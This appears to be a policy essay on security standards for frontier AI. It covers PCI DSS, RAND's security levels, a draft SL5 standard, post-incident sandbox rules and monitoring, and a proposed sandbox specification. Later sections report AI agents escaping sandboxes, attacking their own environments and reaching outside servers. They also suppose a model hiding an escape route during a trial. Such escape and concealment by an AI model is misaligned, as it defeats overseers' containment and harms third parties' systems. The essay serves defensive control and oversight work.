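| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |

The figures to 2017 come from Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2018). The last figure comes from Security Management's *Payment Problems*, which also reports that 2019 was the third yearly fall in a row. The earliest dates may be off by a year, because Digital Transactions reported 20% as the latest figure when Verizon published its 2015 report. For the version of the standard in effect from 2019 to March 2024, Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives only the summary finding that fewer than half of companies had a programme that kept their controls in place.

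The measure is harsh because a company fails if it lacks even one control. If a company had a 99.8% chance of having each of 300 controls in place, and lapses were independent, it would pass all 300 only 55% of the time (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). A low figure could therefore mean that many companies had missed a single control. But Verizon also reported that the companies that failed in 2017 lacked 16.4% of the controls on average, or about 49 out of 300, so many of them had much larger gaps.

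The sample is a bigger problem. Violino (2015) describes that year's data as assessments by Verizon's own staff at large multinational firms in more than 30 countries. For later reports, Verizon pooled anonymised interim reports from its contributors. Neither is a random sample of companies that take cards, and small shops are probably missing. The mix of companies also changes from year to year, which may explain part of the rise to 2016 and the fall after it. Verizon also stands to gain from showing that compliance is hard to maintain.

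Despite those limits, the figures suggest that even among large firms with professional assessors, full compliance often lapses between assessments. The Verizon report also found that companies were consistently worst at sustaining Requirement 11, the part of the standard on regular testing. Requirement 11 includes vulnerability scans and other checks as well as the tests of separation, so the finding doesn't show how often companies skipped the separation tests.

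Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) states that in nearly 300 card breaches it investigated from 2010 to 2016, no company was fully compliant with the payment card rules at the time. If compliance made no difference, and even a tenth of companies were fully compliant at any moment, about 30 of those 300 should have been. So compliance may well protect companies. But investigators who arrive after a breach know where to look, and they may nearly always be able to find some requirement the company had missed.

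### The customized approach

Until 2022, a company that couldn't meet a requirement as written could use a "compensating control", but only if it had a legitimate technical or business constraint. Version 4 of the standard, published that year, added the "customized approach" for companies that could meet the requirement as written but would rather do something else. Most requirements now have a stated objective, which a company can meet by its own means.

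For the separation tests, the ordinary requirement is a penetration test every 12 months and after any change. The objective is that technical testing periodically verifies the separation "to be continually effective, including after any changes". A company might propose, for example, to have software attack the boundary every night in place of the annual test. It would then have to:

- document the control and analyse the risks;
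- test the control, and record the methods and results;
- keep monitoring whether it works;
- hand all this evidence to an assessor.

The assessor designs tests for that control and carries them out. An assessor who helped design the control can't assess it. The control should provide at least as much security as the ordinary requirement. Companies that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use this approach.

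PCI DSS handles substitute measures better than most of the flexible clauses in AI companies' frameworks, such as Anthropic's, which let the company judge its own substitutes. Under PCI DSS, a company can follow the precise rule as written, or depart from it if it produces more evidence than the rule itself would require.

However, the requirement becomes harder to check. "Periodically" replaces 12 months, although the company must justify the interval it chooses with a written risk analysis. Two assessors could also design different tests for the same nightly attack software and reach different verdicts. The company and its assessor are expected to agree that the control meets the objective, and in some cases the assessor may be an accredited employee of the company, if the card companies allow it.

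The approach also demands a lot of the company. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, reserves it for firms with dedicated risk management staff who can design, test and maintain their own controls, and says that both flexible options are "often misunderstood". Frontier AI companies could presumably afford such staff. It is unknown whether the extra flexibility has made card data safer. In 2024 Verizon thought it was too early to judge version 4, and by June 2026 the Council had already begun work on the next version, according to its *Request for Comments*.

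## RAND's five security levels and the standard built on the highest

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which class a system can probably stop from stealing a model's weights. The payment card rules, by contrast, require companies to attack their own defences but don't specify how strong an attacker those defences must withstand. Google DeepMind bases the security levels in its framework on RAND's scale, and an EU code of practice refers to it.

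### Five classes of attacker

The classes depend on the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. Labels such as "cybercrime syndicates" are only examples of who might have those resources.

| Level | The system can probably stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
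| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 and their own attack infrastructure |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million and major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million and state powers such as intercepting communications |
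| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion and access built up over decades |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and from SL3 to SL4, but a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5.

The third class includes both a gang that has to break in and a senior researcher who already has access. RAND groups them because they cost about the same to defend against, although the defenses only partly overlap. A company that claims SL3 therefore has to be able to stop both. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard fell short of SL3 as written, because it did not cover insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

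The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

### From attack routes to safeguards

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, a military takeover and attacks on out-of-date software. Nearly all have been tried on real systems, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

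The experts rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed the target was an average technology company with security equivalent to SL1. If a route scored above 1 for a class, the safeguards against it had to be in place by the corresponding level. Eight routes scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for states, so a company needs safeguards against them only at SL4 or SL5. After further consultation, RAND added measures that don't correspond to any single route, such as backup layers of defence.

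The resulting lists, which RAND calls benchmarks, are cumulative. Three of the safeguards show how they tighten:

| Level | Where the weights are | Who looks for weaknesses | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in a cloud provider's data centre, encrypted | The company's own staff, at least once a year | Not specified |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | Outside reviewers as well | Not specified |
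| SL3 | In centrally managed storage, which users reach through software that makes copying harder | An "elite" outside team with access to the design and code | Two |
| SL4 | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Testers who try to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools | Four |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use | Staff who also search for crucial flaws nobody has found yet | Eight |

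The SL3 benchmark also includes NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent" as a single item. That item covers all 110 requirements that MORSECORP and other defence contractors struggled to meet.

Some measures are easy to check. At SL2, for example, a company must install security updates within seven days on personal devices and within 21 days on production systems. Assessors will find it harder to agree on which testers are "elite". They can count layers of security but may disagree about whether the layers are independent, for instance if one administrator can switch off two of them.

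### Why no checklist proves a level

A security level is a prediction about what would happen if someone attacked. RAND describes its benchmarks as estimated minimum requirements that are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and intends them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace the team's judgement. A company that lacks many of the SL3 measures is probably below SL3, but having all of them doesn't guarantee that it has reached SL3. One forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server might keep it below that level, because strong defences against one route of attack don't make up for weak defences against another.

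A company's security record doesn't establish whether it met a level either, because the definitions don't put numbers on "likely" or "most". Suppose a system at SL4 has a 90% chance of stopping each standard operation by a state. RAND estimates that the top countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. If ten of them target the same company, and the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The company would probably lose its weights but could still argue that it had been at SL4. A clean record proves little because, according to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

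The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more deeply about those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Assessors who held these opposing views could give the same company very different levels.

RAND still argues for having levels because, without them, companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. That seems right, since two companies that both promise "robust" security may have entirely different attackers in mind. If both promise SL3 instead, they have at least agreed on which attackers to stop.

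### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published a first attempt to turn SL5, RAND's top level, into detailed requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a non-profit project that wants to give American AI companies the option of reaching SL5. Security staff from those companies contributed to the draft. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but this doesn't imply that they endorse all of it.

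The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is based on NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. Many of these controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. The draft is an "overlay", meaning it repeats the text of selected controls, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI. It contains 43 controls in ten families, counting the catalogue's optional enhancements separately. Of these, 42 come from SP 800-53, and the other, an inventory of suppliers, comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risks.

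Under the draft, a company would move its most sensitive work to a network with no outside connections:

- The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", sealed-off parts of that network. Each enclave would be in a single facility and run only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed.
- The rooms would have shielding against radio signals, double doors that let people through one at a time, and no wireless devices. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.
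- The AI chips would protect the weights even from the computer they are plugged into. Thiergart and colleagues note that current commercial chips don't fully do this.

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to arrange, mainly buildings, chips, suppliers and staff vetting. Later versions will add most of the ordinary controls, starting from the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data. The draft also doesn't provide for serving the public, because the network it describes has no publicly accessible parts. It is intended mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more used internally than sold as a product.

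The standard makes some requirements specific enough for an assessor to check. A company must rescreen the staff with the highest access every 13 months and put two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every connection between sites. The racks that hold the weights must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Other controls rely mostly on another document for their detail, and ten of the 43 mainly require the company to apply SP 800-161.

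### One requirement from threat to evidence

The control called "Prevent Exfiltration", numbered SC-7(10) in the catalogue, shows how far the draft gets towards a checkable requirement.

1. **Threat:** An attacker with a state's resources has got into a weight enclave and tries to send the weights out unnoticed.
2. **Control:** Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how much data can leave per second. The limit works even if nobody detects the theft.
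3. **Setting:** The company chooses a limit low enough to make stealing the weights "infeasible within acceptable time scales".
4. **Evidence:** The company runs tests in which it tries to get data out.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the company wants stealing them to take at least two years. Dividing two trillion bytes by 63 million seconds gives a limit of about 32 kilobytes per second for everything leaving the enclave. At roughly six bytes per English word, that is about 5,000 words per second. If the company ran 10,000 AI agents that each wrote ten words per second, they would need nearly twenty times as much.

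Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within such a limit, such as removing a model's written reasoning and combining results before they leave the enclave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. They concede that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. The experts RAND consulted had already disagreed about this kind of limit. Some called it an extremely useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

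Two assessors could measure the hardware's top speed and calculate how long a theft would take, but they couldn't determine whether the company complied, because the draft sets neither a minimum time for a theft nor an interval between tests. The draft lists the size of the limit as an open question. Under the current wording, a company could accept a week as the time scale and test the limit once a decade. The payment card rules set a minimum frequency for testing. Specifying both numbers would make SC-7(10) one of the most checkable requirements proposed for AI security.

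Thiergart and colleagues point out that the limit also works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send. It would do almost nothing to protect a research idea that fits in a paragraph.

### Protecting research know-how

RAND took up that problem in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which extended the levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance. A thief who learns how to train better models can use the method repeatedly, given enough chips and skilled staff, whereas stolen weights provide one working model.

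A workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts produced a list of 44 ways to steal insights. Six are specific to know-how, and these include learning from former employees, drawing someone out in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The five "insight security levels" use the same five classes of attacker as before.

Know-how is harder to confine than model weights. The weights are a huge file that a company can keep on a few servers, and most people who use the file don't need to be able to copy it. An insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it, and engineers often have to understand it to do their jobs. Some of the most valuable insights are also short. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an overheard phone call could have leaked the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which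 modern language models are based.

Their main defence is to divide the knowledge into compartments, so that few people know all of it. The divisions become stricter at each level:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it.
- At level 3, the company formally defines each compartment and lists who may enter it.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and staff face strict rules on travel and must report certain relationships.
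- At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on protected insights ends, and staff might live on site.

These rules would hinder AI research, since researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that the top levels would be expensive but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it.

The framework lets companies decide which insights need protection, just as the first power grid rules let companies decide which assets were critical. If a company says it protects its insights at level 3, outsiders don't know which insights it means. The company can hardly publish a list of them, because even the titles might give something away, so an auditor would probably have to check the claim confidentially. A company may also choose different levels for different things, such as level 4 for its weights and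 level 2 for its know-how. A claim to be "at SL4" is therefore incomplete unless the company specifies what the level applies to.

### Which levels companies have reached

Public statements rule out high levels more clearly than they confirm lower ones. In 2024, RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible", but that many organisations already had many of the measures for the lower levels. The Institute for Security and Technology states on its undated project page that current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of SL5. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most frontier developers might already be taking measures like those at the lower insight levels.

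Anthropic went further in August 2026, when it admitted that no frontier developer can stop the attackers Anthropic's own standard excludes. If it is right, the whole industry is probably below SL4, which covers states, and may be below SL3, which covers insiders. None of these statements assigns a level to a named company. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels for its models, but that doesn't show that the company has reached them.

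### Do levels built for theft help with containment?

RAND deliberately limited its 2024 report to the theft, copying or imitation of model weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company's servers. An attack like that need not expose the developer's own weights, so it wouldn't count as a failure to meet any of the five levels.

Thiergart and colleagues reply that a misaligned model is a kind of insider, and that defences against states would also do much to contain it. This is plausible at SL5. Agents on a network with no outside connections could not have reached Hugging Face, and their software would have come through a screened holding area instead of an online server.

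But the draft leaves measures specifically for misaligned models to future versions. It would let AI models run experiments outside the weight enclaves, on the wider closed network, and specifies little about how to confine the models beyond using physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. An agent that escaped from its machine could still sabotage other research on that network. The overlap is also smaller at the lower levels, where systems stay connected to the internet and where companies are likely to be for some time.

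### Can a company award itself a level?

Nothing in RAND's scheme prevents a company from declaring that it has reached SL3. The SL5 draft has a similar weakness. It takes its rules for buildings from American intelligence agencies, which require a government official to approve each site, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager give that approval. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. MORSECORP's experience gives reason for doubt, since a consultant using the same detailed list scored the company far lower than it had scored itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' updated frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

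A security level gives outside testers a target. RAND's definition of an SL2 attacker is also a rough budget for a test: one capable person, several weeks and $10,000. An SL3 test might need ten people, several months and up to $1 million, plus a separate test that starts with an insider's access. A frontier AI company could easily afford both. If the testers obtained the model weights, the company would struggle to defend its claim to have reached that level. If they failed, the claim would be more credible but still unproven.

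This doesn't work for the top two levels, because no private testing firm has a state's legal powers or a billion dollars to spend on one break-in. An assessor would have to rely much more on inspecting controls, or on help from government agencies. RAND expects companies will also need such agencies' help to reach SL5.

### Is SL5 possible, and could anyone work under it?

The sceptics among RAND's experts may be right that nothing would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND thought that ready-made products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It tried to include only measures that engineers could develop without new research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a more concrete reply to the sceptics, a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities with strictly divided systems and one-way data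 links. The design is for running trained models, with limited connectivity and fixed software.

Even if SL5 is possible, it may come too late. The task force wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. But Thiergart and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from autonomously building its successor. On that estimate, the models most worth stealing could arrive as early as 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology agrees that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it sooner.

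The task force answers complaints about speed by applying the strictest rules only where the weights are. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, but they could still try out ideas quickly on the rest of the closed network. They would lose direct access to the internet and outside services, and a company that adopted these rules before its rivals might well fall behind. The task force therefore asks companies to start now on the slow parts, such as shielded buildings and new chips, and decide later whether to activate SL5. An outsider could check whether a company had started building, but the draft lets the company decide which models are capable enough to need SL5.

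## Written specifications for a sandbox after the incidents

RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are mostly about theft, and the draft postpones measures for confining a misaligned model until later versions. After the incidents of summer 2026, the organisations running the tests began to write such measures themselves. Their documents are far more specific about sandboxes than the companies' frameworks are, but outsiders can verify little of what these organisations wrote.

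### Three kinds of isolation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already made the word "sandbox" more precise in 2025 with *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which introduces free software for running AI agents in sandboxes and a protocol that classifies isolation on three axes. The settings in this table are invented examples.

| Axis | What it limits | A loose setting | A strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
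| Tooling | The tools the model can use, and whether it can run code | Any command | A calculator |
| Host | The model's ability to break out into the computer that runs the sandbox | A container on a shared machine | A virtual machine on a separate computer |
| Network | The outside systems the model can contact | The whole internet | None |

A sandbox can be strict on one axis and loose on another, so the word "sandboxed" alone gives a reader very little information. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the host isolation held but the network was open. Describing the sandbox axis by axis would have made the open network obvious before the test began.

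The toolkit includes three add-ons for Inspect, AISI's testing software. One runs sets of containers, another manages larger, more complex environments, and the third uses virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI's general principle is that a more capable model or a higher-stakes test needs a more secure sandbox. In its later Engineering Playbook, AISI again tells testers to match containment to the risk of the work.

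AISI leaves the settings to "case-by-case decisions" between a senior person responsible for the test and a technical lead. Two teams could therefore follow the protocol and choose different sandboxes for the same model. But once a team has written down its choice on each axis, an assessor can check whether the machines match.

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model asks for. This gives staff one place to see and restrict what the model does. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, and was still researching defences against models that attack their own sandboxes. By the following summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked their own sandboxes.

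### No internet by default

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Under these rules, testers should by default run every cyber evaluation in a "hardened" sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, through which programs send the model requests and receive its answers. The API keys should stay outside the sandbox, and someone should verify the whole configuration before every evaluation.

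An assessor can check most of this by reading the firewall settings, trying to open other connections and looking for keys. "Hardened" is the exception, because Anthropic doesn't define how strong the sandbox has to be.

Anthropic allows internet access where an evaluation needs it, and will work with the tester to determine whether they can "reliably detect and halt" runs in which the model goes beyond its declared scope. This condition is sensible but sets no numerical threshold, so the two organisations have to agree on what "reliably" means. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that Anthropic cut all live internet access for its own internal evaluations on 9 October.

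Constantin reports that OpenAI intends to keep its ban on live internet access in frontier training until it has better safeguards. An "offline" environment at OpenAI still has some outside connections, which staff need to run the tests and watch them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the approach as "defense in depth", which means using several barriers so that the failure of one doesn't defeat the whole defense.

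In August, OpenAI added the requirement that no single compromise should open a way out of the sandbox. It also said that its strictest safeguards covered all work involving Astra or its cyber models, and all other cyber-related workloads. The isolation rules extend to ordinary software that a model could compromise through its output, such as a program that scores its answers. This defines the scope better than OpenAI's framework does, although the company didn't publish the full list of safeguards in the strictest level.

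AISI connected its agents to the internet because real attackers have access to it too. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they run, and reassess how it designs evaluations and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that it had done all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. AISI resumed most of its evaluations that week and described the work as a first phase.

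### Trying the sandbox before using it

Under Anthropic's rules, before the evaluation begins, testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally the trial takes place inside a second sandbox. The payment card rules similarly require companies to attack their own network boundaries, but Anthropic's version starts from the inside and uses the model that the sandbox has to contain.

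Anthropic's recommendations are less exact than the card rules in other ways. They call for testing "at length" because partners may run an evaluation thousands of times, but they set no minimum number of attempts. They also don't say that a tester who finds a hole must repeat the test after fixing it.

Another rule is that testers should confirm that every task can be solved in principle, because an agent given an impossible task or an offline target will often look for another way to complete it. The ExploitGym incident fits this explanation fairly well, since the agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An assessor can check this by running a known solution to each task, although that won't work for tasks at the limit of what anyone can do.

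Anthropic's search of its recent internal evaluations shows why checking the configuration matters as much as strengthening the sandbox. In evaluations that used the company's sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach off-limits outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

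### Stopping a run

Anthropic wants its testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. The monitor should be given the scope of the exercise and, if a run goes outside it, should alert a person and end the exercise. Inside the company, a classifier now blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs.

OpenAI requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. For the last step, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

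Together these limits allow just over an hour between the first detection and the halt, which is long enough for an agent to do a lot of damage. A faster process covers the most obvious breach, a model reaching the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects this.

Control Room covers every research workload in which a model produces output, and OpenAI built it to stop that output if Control Room goes down. Both claims are unusually easy to test. An assessor could order halts at random times, measure how long each took, and then switch off Control Room to see whether the models stopped. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

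The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gives similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November. It tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. It also recommends short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke.

ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's rule that every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network limits is compatible with this advice, because Anthropic treats the prompt as one of several layers of protection. An assessor should still not count a well-written prompt as a barrier.

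### Who has to follow any of this

Anthropic has "asked" its testers to commit to its rules, most of which use the word "should". It decides who gets its unreleased models, so it can presumably refuse access to a tester who won't agree, but it names no penalty for one who agrees and then breaks a rule. Anthropic says it also follows the rules internally. They don't cover customers who use models with normal safeguards.

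OpenAI's requirements bind its own staff, and the company can change them. In September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its early guidelines for this documentation cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI would like the documents to become full safety cases but calls this an "aspirational north star". It says each new level of AI ability brings complexity that engineers in aviation or nuclear power don't face. By November, OpenAI had set out its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

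A safety case helps an outsider only if someone can test its assumptions. OpenAI's September assumption about internet access was testable, unlike a claim such as "the sandbox is robust."

The two government bodies offer advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It could hardly do more at present, since it has no legal power even to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). ASD wrote its guidance mainly for senior leaders at any organisation that tests AI for cyber security work, and excluded systems already in everyday use.

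The following table applies the six questions to these documents. "Rule" means the publisher requires something of its staff or asks its partners to commit to it, "practice" means the publisher describes what it does, and "advice" means readers may ignore it.

| | Anthropic, for outside testers | OpenAI, for research | AISI | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected? | Systems outside the sandbox (rule) | The internet and other internal networks (rule) | People and systems outside the task (practice) | Systems, networks and resources (advice) |
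| Against whom? | Unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards (rule) | Models, and untrusted code or services they may compromise (rule) | Agents that exceed their task (practice) | Agents that misuse tools, permissions or networks; each organisation works out how (advice) |
| Where is the boundary? | One outside connection, to the model's interface (rule) | No live internet in frontier training (rule) | Tighter limits on internet access (practice) | The whole testing set-up, including supporting infrastructure (advice) |
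| Which exceptions? | Internet access, if runs can be reliably halted (rule) | Some links for running and watching tests (practice) | Case-by-case settings under the 2025 toolkit (advice) | Limited permissions, set by each organisation (advice) |
| What test? | A check before every evaluation and a supervised escape trial (rule) | Attacks by its own strongest models (practice) | Monitoring during each test (practice) | Shutdown drills (advice) |
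| Who checks, with what consequence? | The tester; a run that leaves its scope ends (rule) | Staff; they pause a run if they can't rule out a serious breach (rule) | AISI, with government support; it had paused its riskiest tests (practice) | The organisation's own leaders (advice) |
| What could an outsider verify? | The wording; testers can also check their own machines | Software fixes that OpenAI sent to public projects | The toolkit's public code | The wording |

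The fixes in OpenAI's column address flaws that its models found when they attacked the new environment. The flaws were in the virtual machines and in the separation between tasks, and Constantin reports that OpenAI sent repairs to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. These public repairs are decent evidence that the testers looked hard, but they don't show that the environment is now secure. Wijk and colleagues reviewed the Hugging Face incident from outside, but OpenAI's planned repairs were not within the scope of their review.

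OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers and others to "secure the systems they control". That phrase is as vague as the White House commitments of 2023, so a law that used it would need an accompanying specification.

### "The model is evaluated in a secure sandbox", rewritten

The specification below is an illustration. No organisation has adopted it, and all the numbers are invented, though several clauses borrow from the published rules. It is written for a hypothetical company testing a model on its own machines with the misuse filters switched off. It protects every system outside the sandbox from the model and any program the model runs. It does not cover attempts by people to steal the weights.

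| Clause | Test | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An inventory lists every machine in the sandbox and every service those machines can contact. | Scan the network from inside and compare the results with the inventory. | Inventory, scan, a week of traffic logs | The scan and logs show nothing that the inventory lacks. |
| 2. The sandbox can open only one outside connection, to the model's interface. | In the hour before each evaluation, a script tries 200 other addresses, half of them inside the company. | Script output with times, firewall settings | All 200 attempts fail. |
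| 3. No service on the inventory can reach the internet. | Run the same script from each service. | Script output for each service | Every attempt to reach an internet address fails. |
| 4. No password or key in the sandbox works anywhere else. | Search the starting files for credentials and try each one on the company's other systems. | Search results, login records | None works. |
| 5. Separate runs cannot exchange information. | One run leaves a marked file everywhere it can write, and another looks for the marks. | Records of both runs | The second run finds none. |
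| 6. Skilled attackers have tried to get out. | The model makes 300 supervised attempts and two outside specialists spend ten days each, inside a second sandbox with no internet. Repeat after any change to the boundary. | Transcripts, timesheets, the specialists' report | Nobody leaves the inner sandbox. If somebody does, staff repair the hole and the full trial starts again. |
| 7. Every prompt states the permitted targets, actions and network limits, and every task is solvable within them. | Read the prompts and run a known solution to each task. | Prompts, solution logs | No prompt lacks a limit, and every solution works. |
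| 8. A monitor stops any run that tries to cross the boundary. | Stage 20 harmless violations without warning the staff on duty. | Drill records | The monitor stops all 20 within 60 seconds and alerts a person within five minutes. |
| 9. Only the head of security can grant an exception, in writing, for a single evaluation. | Compare the firewall's change log with the list of exceptions. | Change log, signed exceptions | Every change that opens a connection has an exception with an earlier date. |
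| 10. If any clause fails during an evaluation, staff stop all runs and tell an outside auditor within 24 hours. | The auditor compares alerts with stop times and notices. | Alert log, halt records, notices | Every failure has a stop and a notice on time. |

Clause 2 would have exposed the open connection in the environment that Irregular ran for Anthropic. OpenAI's package server would have failed clause 3, and the message board that OpenAI's agents built on it would have failed clause 5. AISI could still have given its agents internet access, but a named person would first have had to sign an approval covering only that evaluation.

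An assessor needs access to different kinds of evidence for different clauses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes procedural information (such as reports and control designs), operational information (such as interviews and incident records), and technical information (such as logs and code). An assessor who saw only procedural information could read the signed exceptions under clause 9 but couldn't tell whether someone had changed the firewall without one. Checking clauses 1 to 5 depends almost entirely on technical information.

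Two assessors should agree on most of the table. They are most likely to disagree about clause 6, because ten days of a specialist's work would count the same regardless of the specialist's skill. The clause also requires 20 working days of specialist time after "any change to the boundary", so a team that adjusted its firewall every week could never comply. A real version would have to define which changes count, and that definition could easily contain a loophole.

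### What a pass would not settle

A trial without an escape shows only that the testers found no way out. Suppose the model escapes in 1% of attempts. The chance that it fails 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 failed attempts can't comfortably rule out a 1% escape rate. At that rate, an evaluation of 5,000 runs with one attempt per run would produce about 50 escapes. More failed attempts would rule out lower rates, but they may all miss the same flaw. The model might also hide an escape route during the trial to use it later, which is one reason to have human specialists and other models test the sandbox too.

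Direct checks avoid part of this problem. A script that tried to connect to a system outside the sandbox would have found the open connection immediately. A short trial that relied on a model misbehaving could easily have missed it, because only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved break-ins to real systems.

A pass can also go out of date even if nobody changes the sandbox. OpenAI's agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but Constantin reports that the company expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about. Anthropic's rule handles this fairly well because the model being tested also probes the sandbox, so each new model tests it again. A one-year certificate, like those in the payment card industry, would last much too long. It would make more sense for a pass to expire whenever a more capable model enters the sandbox.

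Testers' strongest objection may be that an offline test can understate what a model can do. A criminal using the model would have search engines and downloadable tools. If a model scores just below a danger threshold because it lacked them, the company may apply weaker safeguards than it should. OpenAI's stored copy of the web reduces this problem, and testers can supply fixed copies of common tools, but neither fully replaces a live connection.

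Testers could estimate how much working offline lowers a model's score by using an older model that they already trust with internet access. If that model solved 60 of 100 tasks with the internet and 50 without, its offline score would be about a sixth too low. A newer model might make better use of the internet, so testers should treat this correction as a minimum and leave a wider margin below the threshold. This seems better than connecting the most capable model first and relying on monitors to catch it if it misbehaves.

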